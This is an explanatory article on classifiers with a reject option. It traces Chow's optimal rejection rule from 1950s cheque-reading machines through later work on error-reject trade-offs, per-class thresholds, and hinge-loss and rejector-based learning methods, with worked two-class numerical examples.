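# Classification with a reject option: Chow's rule, its successors, and why rejection does not by itself handle unknown inputs

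## What a classifier with a reject option does

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Given an image of a handwritten digit, for instance, it returns one of the ten labels 0 to 9. A classifier with a reject option can also return no label. Engineers have used the option since the 1950s, when they built the first machines that read print, and it has since spread to fields such as medical diagnosis, where a wrong answer can do serious harm. Older papers use the word "rejection" for returning no label, and many recent ones use "abstention".

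*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021), a survey of the field, describes a classifier with a reject option as a predictor combined with a rejector. The predictor maps every input to a label, and the rejector determines whether to output that label or a special "no answer" symbol. When the label is withheld, a person usually looks at the input and decides. This saves labour as long as the person sees only a small share of the cases, and it makes sense only where a wrong label is worse than a missing one. If the two are equally bad, the classifier may as well guess, since a guess is sometimes right.

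### Reading cheques in the 1950s

Banks had this imbalance of costs. In 1950 Bank of America was the largest bank in the world and still kept its records by hand, according to *Banking automation*, a short history by SRI, the research institute that built a machine to take over the work. The machine, ERMA (Electronic Recording Machine, Accounting), made its debut in 1955. It handled 33,000 accounts in the time a human teller needed for 250, according to the Computer History Museum's *ERMA can do it*. It had to read three numbers on each cheque, which identified the bank, the customer's account and the cheque itself.

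Reading the cheques was the hardest part. According to *SRI ERMA History*, an account of the project by the engineering museum SMECC, the engineers first tried optical scanning of characters and codes in various colours and fluorescent inks. These schemes worked in the laboratory, but on real cheques, where cancellation stamps and endorsements lay over the characters, "the error and reject rates rose to prohibitive levels". Magnetic ink solved the problem, and the American Bankers Association recommended it for the whole industry in 1956. Manufacturers took longer to agree on a typeface. NIST, the US standards agency, dates their unanimous choice to November 1958 and the published standard to April 1959.

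Errors and rejects appear together in that account because a designer can reduce one by accepting more of the other. A misread account number takes money from the wrong person's account, and nothing reveals the mistake when the number is read, whereas a rejected cheque takes up a little of a clerk's time. The US National Bureau of Standards' *Automatic Character Recognition* (1961), a survey of reading machines, pointed out that a designer could set the reject threshold high enough to reject every character ambiguous enough to make a misreading likely. Several reading machines then under development displayed the unrecognised character to an operator, who typed in the right one.

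The bureau also calculated how high the reject rate could be before a reader stopped saving an office money. In one example, an office has ten keypunch operators at $4,000 a year each and buys a $100,000 reader, which it writes off over five years. The reader costs $20,000 a year, as much as five operators, so the office breaks even if the reader rejects half of all documents and five operators stay on to type those in. With a $300,000 reader and fifty operators, the break-even reject rate is 70%. The bureau suggested halving such figures for safety, which gives 25% and 35% in these examples. Actual rates could be far lower. At the Atlantic City Electric Company, a reader for customer accounts had a reject rate of 2% and no errors "as yet discovered", though this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because undiscovered errors matter most.

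Before the banks had settled on their typeface, C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, studied which characters a reading machine should decline. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) describes a reader for numerals in magnetic ink. Each character passes a permanent magnet, which magnetises the ink, and then a read head, which converts the character into a time-varying electrical signal. A delay line with taps along its length holds the signal so that the machine can measure its voltage at many points at once. The machine must use only these voltages to name the character or, in Chow's words, "reject if the data are ambiguous".

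In the simplest design, each possible character has its own channel, which multiplies the voltages by weights that match the character's ideal form and adds up the results. With perfect printing and a noiseless device, the correct channel always has the largest output. With worn type or electrical noise, it may not, and the two largest outputs may be nearly equal. As a rough safeguard, Chow mentioned rejecting a character whenever the second-largest output exceeds some fixed fraction of the largest. To find the best possible safeguard, he needed to assign a loss to each outcome. A correct reading has the smallest loss, a reject has a larger one, and a misreading has the largest, usually by a wide margin, because undetected errors were the most serious concern in the design of these machines. The loss can also vary between misreadings. Reading a four as an asterisk may do less damage than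 reading it as a nine, because a nine is also a plausible figure.

VisionBib, a computer vision bibliography, credits Chow's paper with first introducing rejection into classification, in its section *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*. Chow's method compares the probability of the most likely class with a threshold, and most later methods build on it.

### Terms and symbols

Chow's rule is a statement about probabilities, so its terms need defining. *Linear Decision Functions, with Application to Pattern Recognition* (Highleyman, 1962) divides a recognition machine into a receptor, which takes measurements, and a categorizer, which uses them to pick one of the allowable classes. The input, x, is the set of measurements that reaches the categorizer. In Chow's reader it is a list of voltages, and in a modern image classifier it is a list of pixel values. A class, k, is one of the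 labels the categorizer can choose, such as "four". The set of labels is fixed before the machine starts work, which will be important later.

Four quantities connect inputs to classes. The prior, πₖ, is the share of all inputs that belong to class k, so that a bank with many account numbers full of zeros has a high prior for "zero". The class density, p(x | k), measures how often an input of class k produces the measurements x. (For measurements on a continuous scale it is a probability per unit of x, which is why it can exceed 1.) The input density, p(x), measures how common the input x is among the known classes taken together:

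p(x) = the sum, over all known classes k, of πₖ p(x | k)

The posterior, P(k | x), is the probability that an input with measurements x belongs to class k. Bayes' theorem gives it as that class's share of the input density:

P(k | x) = πₖ p(x | k) / p(x)

For every input, the posteriors divide a total probability of 1 among the known classes, so a class missing from the list gets none.

Four quantities measure how well a classifier with a reject option performs. The error rate, E, is the share of all inputs that receive a wrong label. The rejection rate, R, is the share of all inputs that receive no label. Coverage, c = 1 − R, is the share of all inputs that the classifier accepts and labels. Selective risk, E / c, is the share of accepted inputs that receive a wrong label.

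Selective risk and the error rate are easy to confuse, and the difference between them grows as coverage falls. Suppose a character-reading machine is given 1,000 characters, rejects 500 and misreads 10. Its error rate is 1%, because the 10 errors are divided by all 1,000 characters. Its selective risk is 2%, because they are divided by only the 500 it accepted. Selective risk is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to trust an accepted reading. Chow worked with the error rate, while much of the recent literature reports selective risk, so comparing results across the decades requires converting one into the other. Neither figure is very informative without the coverage, since a machine that rejects everything has an error rate of zero.

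In practice nobody knows these rates exactly, so engineers estimate them by experiment. The usual procedure, which Highleyman described in *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962), is to run the machine on sample patterns that were not used in its design. The proportion it misreads and the proportion it rejects are then estimates of the two probabilities. The machine can count its own rejects, but to count its errors someone has to find out what each character was, which is slow and expensive for a large data set.

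### An example with two classes

A small artificial example, which can be worked out by hand, illustrates these quantities. It has a single measurement x and two equally common classes, A and B, so each class has a prior of one half. Inputs follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with variance 1 in both classes, with mean −1 for class A and +1 for class B. The means are two standard deviations apart, so the curves overlap considerably. Chow's 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, treats the general case, in which the means can be any distance apart. Agrawala (1977) reprinted it alongside the 1957 paper in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

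The posterior of B takes two steps. The priors are equal and cancel, so only the ratio of the class densities counts. The density of B at x is proportional to exp(−(x − 1)²/2) and that of A to exp(−(x + 1)²/2), with the same constant in front. Divide the first by the second and the squares cancel, which leaves exp(2x). The posterior of B is therefore

P(B | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

and the posterior of A is whatever remains up to 1. At three values of x the quantities come out as follows.

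| x | Class density of A | Class density of B | Input density | Posterior of A | Posterior of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 0.226 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.054 | 0.027 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

At x = 0, halfway between the means, the two classes are equally likely. At x = 1, the centre of class B, the posterior of B is 88%, so about one input in eight with that measurement is an A. At x = 3 the posterior of B is 99.8%, although inputs there are rare, with a density about a ninth of that at x = 0. The posterior depends only on the share of the density that each class contributes, not on the total density.

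Without a reject option, the best classifier chooses the class with the larger posterior, which is A for negative x and B for positive x. It misclassifies an input of class B when x is below 0, more than one standard deviation below the mean of B, where a normal distribution has 15.9% of its mass. By symmetry, it misclassifies the same share of class A, so the error rate is 15.9%. More training data or a more sophisticated model cannot lower this rate, because the classes overlap in the measurement itself. Lowering it requires either another measurement or the option to reject some inputs.

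If the classifier now declines to label any x between −0.5 and 0.5, it rejects about 242 of 1,000 inputs and labels the other 758, 67 of them wrongly. The error rate drops from 15.9% to 6.7%, coverage is 75.8% and selective risk is 8.8%. Without the reject option, the classifier would have labelled about 92 of the rejected inputs wrongly and the other 150 or so correctly. Chow's 1970 paper makes the same point in general terms. A reject option turns some correct answers into rejects along with potential errors, so avoiding one error usually takes more than one reject. The limits of −0.5 and 0.5 are arbitrary, but the band between them contains exactly the inputs whose largest posterior is below 73%, and Chow proved that a cut-off of this kind is optimal.

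All of this assumes that each input is an A or a B, just as Chow's model assumed that each signal under the read head came from a character on the list. But a real machine might read a letter when its list contains only numerals. An input may therefore be hard to label because it lies between known classes, or because it belongs to none of them, which makes it an unknown input. Hendrickx and colleagues call rejection in the first case ambiguity rejection and in the second novelty rejection. A rule made for inputs between known classes may fail on unknown inputs. The question is when and why it fails, and what would have to be added to it.

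## Chow's rule and the trade-off between errors and rejections

Chow's rule compares, at each input x, the expected cost of the best available label with the cost of returning no label. In its simplest form it uses one cost for all correct labels, one for all rejections and one for all errors. A classifier that gives x the label k is right with probability P(k | x), so

expected cost of label k = P(k | x) × (correct cost) + (1 − P(k | x)) × (error cost)

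This cost falls as the posterior rises, so if the classifier labels x at all, it should choose the class with the largest posterior. Call that posterior m(x). A rejection costs the same whichever class x belongs to, and it is the cheaper choice when

reject cost < error cost − m(x) × (error cost − correct cost)

Solving for m(x) gives Chow's rule, which is to reject x when

m(x) < 1 − t, where t = (reject cost − correct cost) / (error cost − correct cost)

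The reject threshold t is the extra cost of a rejection divided by the extra cost of an error, both measured relative to a correct label. It is also the highest probability of error at which a label is worth giving. If a correct reading costs a bank nothing, having a clerk retype a character costs one unit and a misreading costs ten, then t is 0.1. The machine should then read only those characters whose largest posterior is at least 90%. If a misreading costs a hundred units, t falls to 0.01 and the minimum posterior rises to 99%.

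If t is high enough, Chow's rule never rejects. The posteriors of M classes add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/M. The rule rejects only when the largest posterior is below 1 − t, which cannot happen once t exceeds 1 − 1/M. This limit is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten digits. With two classes, a random guess is wrong half the time, so guessing has a lower expected loss than rejecting if the loss from a rejection is more than half the loss from an error.

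### The 1957 machine

Chow's 1957 paper derived a more general rule than this one and described a machine to apply it. In this rule, the losses for errors, rejections and correct readings can all vary by character. The machine has three stages. The first computes the class density p(x | k) for every character on the list. The second has one channel for each character and one for rejection. Each channel adds up the densities, weighted by the priors and by the losses for its own decision. The third stage selects the channel with the smallest total, whose decision has the lowest expected loss.

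If the loss depends only on whether the machine reads a character correctly, misreads it or rejects it, the second stage becomes much simpler. The channel for character k outputs πₖ p(x | k), the rejection channel outputs (1 − t) p(x), and the machine chooses the option with the largest output. Dividing every output by p(x) turns this comparison into Chow's rule. It also removes the input density from the decision, so the machine treats a rare input exactly like a common one with the same posteriors.

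Chow proves in an appendix to the 1957 paper that no other rule with the same rejection rate makes fewer errors. A shorter proof rescales the costs so that a correct label costs 0, an error 1 and a rejection t. The average cost of any rule is then E + tR, and Chow's rule minimizes it by making the decision with the lowest expected cost at every x. Another rule with the same R therefore cannot have a smaller E. Chow's own proof starts by deleting every x at which the input density is zero, so the theorem does not cover inputs that no known class could produce. It then gives each accepted input its most probable label, which can only reduce the errors, and exchanges accepted inputs with a low m(x) for rejected inputs with a high one, keeping the rejection rate fixed.

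Highleyman (1962) credited Chow with the general solution, though later papers often date the cost model to 1970, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* does. In his 1970 paper, Chow takes the rule as known and works out how errors and rejections change as t varies.

### The 1970 trade-off

Lowering t can only add inputs to the rejected set, so the rejection rate rises and the error rate falls. In 1970, Chow proved two further results that make the trade-off easy to calculate.

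Chow's rule keeps the error rate E at or below the threshold t. Every accepted input has a largest posterior of at least 1 − t, so its label is wrong with probability at most t. Integrating over the accepted inputs gives E ≤ tc, where c is the coverage. Since c is at most 1, E is at most t. Dividing E ≤ tc by c shows that the selective risk, E/c, is also at most t.

The second result gives the rate of exchange between errors and rejections. Lower the threshold slightly, from t to t − Δt, and let ΔR be the share of inputs that the rule now rejects but previously accepted. Each of these inputs would have received a wrong label with probability between t − Δt and t. The error rate therefore falls by at least (t − Δt)ΔR and at most tΔR. As Δt shrinks the two limits meet, and

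dE/dR = −t

Avoiding one more error takes about ten more rejections at t = 0.1 and about a hundred at t = 0.01. The first rejections are the most effective, but with two classes t starts at 0.5, so even then each avoided error takes at least two rejections. The curve of error rate against rejection rate falls steeply at first and then flattens out, which agrees with engineers' experience that the last few errors are very hard to remove.

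In the two-class example, where classes A and B have means −1 and +1, the posterior of B reaches 1 − t at x = ½ ln(1/t − 1), and the posterior of A reaches 1 − t at the negative of that value. The rule rejects everything between these two points. At t = 0.1 they are ±½ ln 9, or about ±1.10, and the normal distribution gives the error and rejection rates.

| t | Rejects when \|x\| is below | Rejection rate | Error rate | Selective risk |
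|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (rejects nothing) | 0% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 20% | 7.7% | 9.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 33% | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 52% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 1.47 | 67% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

Lowering t from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 187 rejections per 1,000 inputs and removes 27 errors, or about seven rejections for each error avoided. This ratio lies between the formula's values of five at t = 0.2 and ten at t = 0.1. The selective risk stays well below t throughout because most accepted inputs have posteriors far above the rule's minimum.

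These rejection rates are high because the classes overlap so much. Chow's formulas for two normal distributions depend only on t and the distance between the means, measured in standard deviations. If that distance is four instead of two, the rule at t = 0.1 rejects 7% of inputs and mislabels 0.5%. Better measurements can therefore improve a reading machine far more than a better threshold can.

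The trade-off need not be smooth. In another of Chow's examples, two equally common classes are spread evenly, class 1 between 0 and 1 and class 2 between 0.5 and 2.5. Only inputs between 0.5 and 1 are ambiguous, and for all of them class 1 has a posterior probability of two thirds. When t is below 1/3, the rule rejects all the ambiguous inputs, which are 37.5% of the total, and makes no errors. When t is 1/3 or higher, it accepts every input and mislabels 12.5% of them. No value of t gives a rejection rate in between, such as 20%, so a designer who wants one has to reject a random selection of the ambiguous inputs.

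Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, looked for limits on these rates that are easier to calculate than the rates themselves. One is a limit on the rejection rate. An input that Chow's rule rejects would have received a wrong label with probability above t, so the error rate without a reject option is at least t times the rejection rate. The rejection rate is therefore at most that error rate divided by t. In the two-class example at t = 0.2, this limit is 79%, while the actual rejection rate is 33%.

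Their other limit uses the equivocation, which is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the class after the measurement. Without rejection, the error rate is at most half the equivocation. Rejection at t = 0.1 lowers this factor from 0.5 to 0.21. The equivocation in the example is about 0.51 bits, so the limits are 26% without rejection and 11% with it, again far above the true error rates of 15.9% and 1.8%.

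Such limits become more useful when the machine takes several independent measurements of each input. Hellman and Raviv showed that the error rate, and the rejection rate at any fixed t, then fall exponentially with the number of measurements. With ten independent measurements instead of one, their method gives an upper limit of 3.4% on the example's rejection rate at t = 0.1. The exact rate falls from 52% to about 0.2%. The reject option is needed because the evidence about an input is weak, and more evidence makes it almost unnecessary if the errors in the measurements are independent, which they would not be if the machine scanned the same smudged character ten times.

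### Classes that the rule never reports

Chow's rule is optimal for the total error and rejection rates, but it can still give a bad result for one class. Hong raised this objection in *A Multiclass Sequential Hypothesis Test With Applications in Pattern Recognition* (1971), a doctoral dissertation published by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Many different patterns of error add up to the same error rate, and a user may find some of them unacceptable. Hong gave an example with three equally likely classes in which the rule rejects the entire region where the second class occurs, so the machine never reports that class. Hong compared this to setting the cost of misclassifying the second class at zero.

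The objection is sound, but the comparison is misleading. With equal costs, an error on the second class counts as much as any other. The rule never reports that class because its posterior never reaches 1 − t. The same thing happens in the two-class example if 10% of the inputs come from a third class, C, with mean 0 and variance 1, and 45% come from each of A and B. The posterior of C is highest at x = 0, where it is 15%, while A and B have 42% each. Since C never has the largest posterior, the rule never reports it at any value of t, or even without the reject option.

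The separate costs in Chow's 1957 paper can make the machine report C, but only if misreading a C and rejecting a C both have high costs. Raising only the cost of misreading a C makes the machine reject more inputs near zero. Suppose an error costs 1 for an A or a B and 10 for a C, and a rejection costs 0.2 for an A or a B and 5 for a C. At x = 0, the expected cost is then 0.85 for the label C, 0.94 for a rejection, and 1.97 for either of the other labels. The machine now reports C whenever x is within 0.53 of zero. It finds about 40% of the Cs, but it also mislabels about a quarter of the As and Bs as C. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the costs are realistic.

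Hong wanted to fix two other rates directly: how often a reported "B" is really a B, and how often the machine reports "Q" when it is shown a Q. Costs determine these rates only indirectly, so a designer would have to try different costs until the rates were right. Hong's test instead keeps taking measurements until one class is sufficiently more likely than the rest. Each measurement recorded how often a line drawn at random across the character crossed the ink, or how much ink the line covered.

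### Estimating the error rate without labels

The relation dE/dR = −t makes it possible to calculate a machine's error rate from its rejections alone. At t = 0 the rule accepts only inputs whose class is certain, so the error rate starts at zero. Raising the threshold admits more inputs, and those admitted at a threshold s are wrong with probability s. Adding up their contributions gives Chow's integral,

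E(t) = −∫ s dR(s), taken from s = 0 to s = t

The minus sign is there because R falls as s rises. Integration by parts gives the equivalent form

E(t) = ∫ R(s) ds − t R(t), over the same range

Without a reject option, the last term is zero and the error rate is the area under the curve of R against t. In the two-class example that area is 0.159, which matches the error rate of 15.9%.

Adding up probabilities gives the expected number of errors without requiring the true labels. Suppose four characters have largest posteriors of 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60. If the machine labels all four, the expected number of errors is 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.66, an error rate of 16.5%. If t is 0.25, the machine rejects the last character, and the expected number of errors drops to 0.26, or 6.5% of all four.

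The method works only if the posteriors are correct and every input belongs to a known class. Suppose a batch of 1,000 characters includes 50 letters, and a classifier whose only classes are digits gives each letter a posterior of 0.99 for some digit. The classifier accepts and mislabels all 50 letters, but the calculation counts only half an error for them (50 × 0.01). An error rate calculated this way therefore does not measure how a classifier handles unknown inputs.

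Chow also suggested using the curves to check a model. A designer who assumes a form for the class densities can calculate the expected trade-off and compare it with the one the machine produces. In *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions*, Fukunaga and Kessell (1972) turned this suggestion into statistical tests that need no labels. For each test input, they calculated 1 − m(x), the probability that the best label is wrong. The simplest test compares the average of these values with the error rate that the model predicts. A second sorts the values into intervals and compares the number in each interval with the predicted number, and a third compares the whole distribution with the predicted one. The second and third tests take more computation but should detect more kinds of faulty model.

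Averaging these probabilities also takes fewer simulated inputs than counting errors. When a true model is too complicated to solve by hand, engineers simulate inputs from it and count the errors, so each input contributes 0 or 1. The probability of error varies less from input to input than the error itself. With two classes and an error rate of 10%, the variance per input is 0.09 for the count and at most 0.04 for the average of probabilities, by Fukunaga and Kessell's formula, so averaging gives the same precision with fewer than half as many inputs.

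The results were much worse when the model had to be estimated from data. Fukunaga and Kessell simulated two normally distributed classes with eight measurements per input, using figures from earlier work on the letters A and B. When they estimated the means and spread of each class from training samples, the error rate inferred from rejections was far below the actual rate. A classifier with badly estimated densities produces posteriors that are too extreme, so it rejects too few inputs, and the formula then gives too low an error rate. For two classes with the same spread, they found that each class needed at least ten training samples per measurement before the trade-off came reasonably close to the optimum. Classes with different spreads needed somewhat more.

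### Replacing the densities with neighbours

A designer who does not know the form of the densities can avoid modelling them by replacing the posterior with a vote. The rule in Hellman (1970), *The Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule with a Reject Option*, finds the k labelled training examples closest to x and accepts x only if at least k′ of them belong to the same class. With k = 10 and k′ = 9, it rejects x unless at least nine of the ten agree. As the training set grows, the neighbours of x come to have almost the same posteriors as x, and their labels behave like random draws from those posteriors. The vote then roughly estimates m(x), and k′/k takes the place of 1 − t.

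Because this rule is rough, it makes more errors than Chow's rule at the same rejection rate. The difference is easiest to calculate when k and k′ are both 2. If the posterior probability of B at x is p, the two neighbours disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) and agree on the wrong label with probability p(1 − p). In the two-class example with unlimited training data, the rule rejects 22% of inputs and mislabels 11%. Chow's rule mislabels 7% at the same rejection rate.

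Hellman bounded the error rate of such rules in terms of the lowest error rate achievable by any classifier. Loizou and Maybank (1987), in *The Nearest Neighbor and the Bayes Error Rates*, later showed that, at equal coverage, the neighbour rule's error rate is at most a fixed multiple of Chow's. They gave an explicit formula for the multiple, which depends on the size of the vote and the number of classes. The neighbour rule can also help to estimate how hard a problem is. Devijver (1979), in *New error bounds with the nearest neighbor rule*, used the rule's error rate with a reject option to derive a lower limit on the best achievable error rate that holds for any underlying distributions.

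Fukunaga and Kessell's *Nonparametric Bayes Error Estimation Using Unclassified Samples* (1973) combined nearest neighbours with Chow's idea of using unlabelled inputs to estimate error. The method needs a labelled training set, but its test inputs can be unlabelled. In the simplest version, a test input counts as half an error if its two nearest training examples have different labels and as no error if they have the same label. With enough training data, the average of these counts lies between half the lowest achievable error rate and the full rate. Voting among more neighbours narrows this range.

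They tried the method on simulated data with two measurements, for which the lowest achievable error rate was 10%. Each of ten trials used 400 training examples and 500 test inputs. A version that estimates the densities by placing a small bell curve on every training example gave an average estimate of 9.8%. With only 25 training examples per class, the averages remained reasonable, but individual trials typically differed by two or three percentage points, which is large relative to an error rate of 10%.

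Such estimates can measure how well a rule could do, but Chow's rule is still not optimal when a classifier's posteriors are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that a single threshold on inaccurate posteriors does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

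## Reject rules learned from data

A designer who has only labelled examples must estimate the posteriors, and errors in the estimates can misplace the rejected region. Suppose that in the two-class example, where A and B are equally common, the training set contains three Bs for every A. A model fitted to it then overstates the odds of B by a factor of three at every x. At t = 0.1 the rule should reject every x between −1.10 and 1.10, but with these posteriors it rejects those between −1.65 and 0.55. It rejects 50% of inputs and mislabels 3.2%, and nearly all the errors are As labelled B.

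No other value of t corrects this, because lowering t widens the rejected band but leaves its centre at −0.55. When the band holds 52% of inputs, the rule still mislabels 2.9%, whereas Chow's rule with the true posteriors mislabels 1.8% at the same rejection rate.

Using a separate threshold for each class does correct it. At t = 0.1, a label needs true odds of at least 9 to 1. Those odds correspond to model odds of 27 to 1 for B, a posterior of 96.4%, and 3 to 1 for A, a posterior of 75%. If the rule requires 96.4% for B and 75% for A, it again rejects exactly the band from −1.10 to 1.10.

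### A threshold for each class

In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto set such class-related thresholds with an algorithm that starts them so low that the classifier rejects nothing. At each step it raises the threshold that gains the most accuracy per additional rejection, and it stops when no step can raise accuracy without exceeding the highest rejection rate the user will tolerate. They also proved that, at any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as a single threshold, as expected, since a single threshold is equivalent to a set of equal ones. The practical benefit depends on how large the gain is and whether it persists on new data.

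Fumera and colleagues tested the method on 10,944 pixels from aerial and radar images of farmland near Feltwell, in England. Each pixel had 15 brightness values and belonged to one of five classes, such as carrots or bare soil. Class thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule at every rejection rate up to 20%, with both a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network. But they chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 test pixels they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds will nearly always fit a given sample better than one, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain would remain on another field.

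A threshold for each class also corrects only some kinds of error. If a model overstates the probability of B relative to A but not relative to a third class, a posterior of 90% for B is too high where A is the main alternative but not where the third class is. No single threshold for B suits both cases. Such thresholds are still used, however. *Naturally Constrained Reject Option Classification* (2025) evaluates them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on wildlife and remote-sensing images.

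Treating the classes separately also makes it possible to limit the error rate of each class. Suppose the classifier in the two-class example may mislabel at most 5% of each class. Since 95% of As lie below 0.64 and 95% of Bs lie above −0.64, the two ranges overlap between −0.64 and 0.64. The classifier can reject the 31% of inputs in the overlap and label the rest. If the limits are 10% for As and 1% for Bs, as they might be if B is a dangerous disease, the overlap runs from −1.33 to 0.28 and contains 38% of inputs.

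Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, worked out how much data a learner needs to find such ranges. With n training examples, the rejection rate exceeds the lowest possible rate by an amount roughly proportional to 1/√n, so halving the excess takes about four times as much data. They also proved that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

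### Plugging estimates into Chow's rule

The simplest way to learn a reject rule is to estimate the posteriors and use them in Chow's rule as if they were correct. Statisticians call this a plug-in rule. Herbei and Wegkamp (2006) analysed it for two classes, A and B, with a loss of 1 for an error and d for a rejection, so d serves as the threshold t. Let q be the posterior of B. Chow's rule labels x as A if q is below d, as B if q is above 1 − d, and otherwise rejects it.

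If the estimate of q is always within ε of the truth, and ε is small, the plug-in rule can make a wrong decision only where q lies within ε of d or of 1 − d. Each wrong decision adds at most ε to the expected loss, because labeling and rejecting have almost the same expected loss near a threshold. The average extra loss is therefore at most ε times the share of inputs for which q is that close to a threshold.

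That share determines how fast the rule improves with more data. The condition in Herbei and Wegkamp's result, as Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) state it in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, is that for some constants C and α, and every distance s,

share of inputs with q within s of d ≤ C sᵅ, and likewise for 1 − d

A larger α means that fewer inputs have posteriors near the thresholds. Under this condition the average extra cost is at most 2C ε¹⁺ᵅ. In the two-class example α is 1, so the extra cost grows with the square of the estimation error. At d = 0.1, Chow's rule has an average cost of 0.0701. Overstating the posterior of B everywhere by 0.02 raises the average cost to 0.0706, and overstating it by 0.04 raises the cost to 0.0721.

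Chow's example with two evenly spread classes is easier still, because the largest posterior is always either 1 or two thirds. At t = 0.2 the rule accepts only if the largest posterior is at least 0.8, so an estimate that is wrong by as much as 0.13 changes no decision. A plug-in rule can work well with mediocre estimates if few inputs have posteriors near the thresholds. The exact value of an estimate far from the thresholds doesn't matter. For example, the rule at d = 0.1 rejects whether q is 0.5 or 0.6.

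### A loss with rejection built in

If only the decisions matter, a learner could skip estimating the posteriors and choose the rule with the lowest average loss on the training examples. But this loss jumps whenever an example changes from accepted to rejected or from right to wrong, which usually makes it too hard to minimize exactly. Bartlett and Wegkamp replaced it with a convex loss, which standard algorithms can minimize efficiently.

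Let y be −1 for class A and +1 for class B, and let the model give each input a score f(x) whose sign indicates the class. The product z = y f(x) is positive when the sign is right. The loss, known as the bent hinge or double hinge loss, is

φ(z) = 1 − az if z < 0
φ(z) = 1 − z if 0 ≤ z < 1
φ(z) = 0 if z ≥ 1

where a = (1 − d)/d. At d = 0.5, a is 1 and this is the ordinary hinge loss, which support vector machines minimize. A support vector machine is a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of similarities to certain training examples. At d = 0.1, a is 9, so the loss climbs nine times as steeply once the score has the wrong sign.

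The bend at zero produces rejection. For a given x, the true class is B with probability q and A with probability 1 − q, so the expected loss is qφ(f) + (1 − q)φ(−f). This loss is piecewise linear in f, with bends at −1, 0 and +1, and moving f beyond −1 or +1 never lowers it, so one of those three scores gives the minimum.

| Score f(x) | Expected loss | Expected loss × d | Decision with that cost |
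|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | q/d | q | label A |
| 0 | 1 | d | reject |
| +1 | (1 − q)/d | 1 − q | label B |

Multiplying the three values by d gives the expected costs that Chow's rule compares. The best score is −1 when q is below d, 0 when q is between d and 1 − d, and +1 when q is above 1 − d. With the ordinary hinge loss, the best score jumps directly from −1 to +1 as q passes one half. A large score from an ordinary support vector machine is therefore poor evidence of a large posterior.

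A model trained on finite data rarely outputs exactly −1, 0 or +1, so the rule rejects when the score is within a chosen cut-off of zero. Bartlett and Wegkamp showed that a cut-off of ½ gives the best guarantee, which is that the learned rule's risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most 2d times its excess bent hinge loss. They also found that learning is faster under Herbei and Wegkamp's condition. For the simplest families of functions, the part of the excess loss due to limited data shrinks like n^(−1/2) without the condition and like n^(−2/3) when α is 1.

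Fumera and Roli built a reject option into the training of support vector machines in 2002. *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2008) objects that their method is no longer convex, takes much more computation and loses sparsity, the property that most training examples drop out of the final formula. Grandvalet and colleagues derived their own double hinge loss, which also allows unequal costs. If missing a disease costs 10, a false alarm costs 2 and a referral to a doctor costs 1, the best rule reports the disease when its probability is above 50%, reports its absence when the probability is below 10%, and refers everyone in between. The loss is designed to estimate the posterior probability accurately only at those two thresholds.

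Their experiments on four small medical data sets showed little benefit. They set the cost of a rejection at 0.45 and compared their rule with Bartlett and Wegkamp's and with an ordinary support vector machine that rejects scores near zero. On data about liver disorders, the average costs were 0.288, 0.309 and 0.289 respectively, and the rejection rates were 8%, 34% and 3%. The differences in cost were well within the variation between trials. When a rejection costs almost as much as a random guess, very different rules can have nearly the same average cost, so this was a weak test of which method rejects the right inputs.

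### A rejector beside the classifier

Every method so far rejects inputs on the basis of the classifier's own output. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, argued that this can be too restrictive, and proposed learning two functions together. A classifier h gives the label by its sign, and a rejector r accepts x only if r(x) is positive. The loss for an input x with true class y is

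L(h, r, x, y) = 1 if r(x) > 0 and h(x) has the wrong sign
L(h, r, x, y) = d if r(x) ≤ 0
L(h, r, x, y) = 0 otherwise

They illustrated the advantage with inputs on a line. To put numbers on their example, suppose x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 3. Below 1, classes A and B are equally likely. Between 1 and 2 the class is always A, and above 2 it is always B. If the classifier has to be a linear function, the best one is h(x) = x − 2, which makes errors only below 1. But its score is closest to zero around x = 2, where it makes no errors, and grows in size toward both ends of the line, so rejecting scores near zero discards correct labels first.

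At d = 0.1, the best threshold on this score rejects everything, for an expected loss of 0.1. The separate rejector r(x) = x − 1 rejects only the noisy region and has an expected loss of 0.033. Training the classifier with its threshold in mind helps somewhat. With h(x) = x − 1 and scores between −1 and 1 rejected, the expected loss is 0.067, because the whole range from 0 to 2 is rejected. The true posteriors would solve the problem without a separate rejector, since they equal one half throughout the noisy region, but a linear score cannot represent them.

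Cortes and colleagues replaced the loss, which is again hard to minimize, with the convex function

max(1 + ½(r(x) − y h(x)), d(1 − r(x)/(1 − 2d)), 0)

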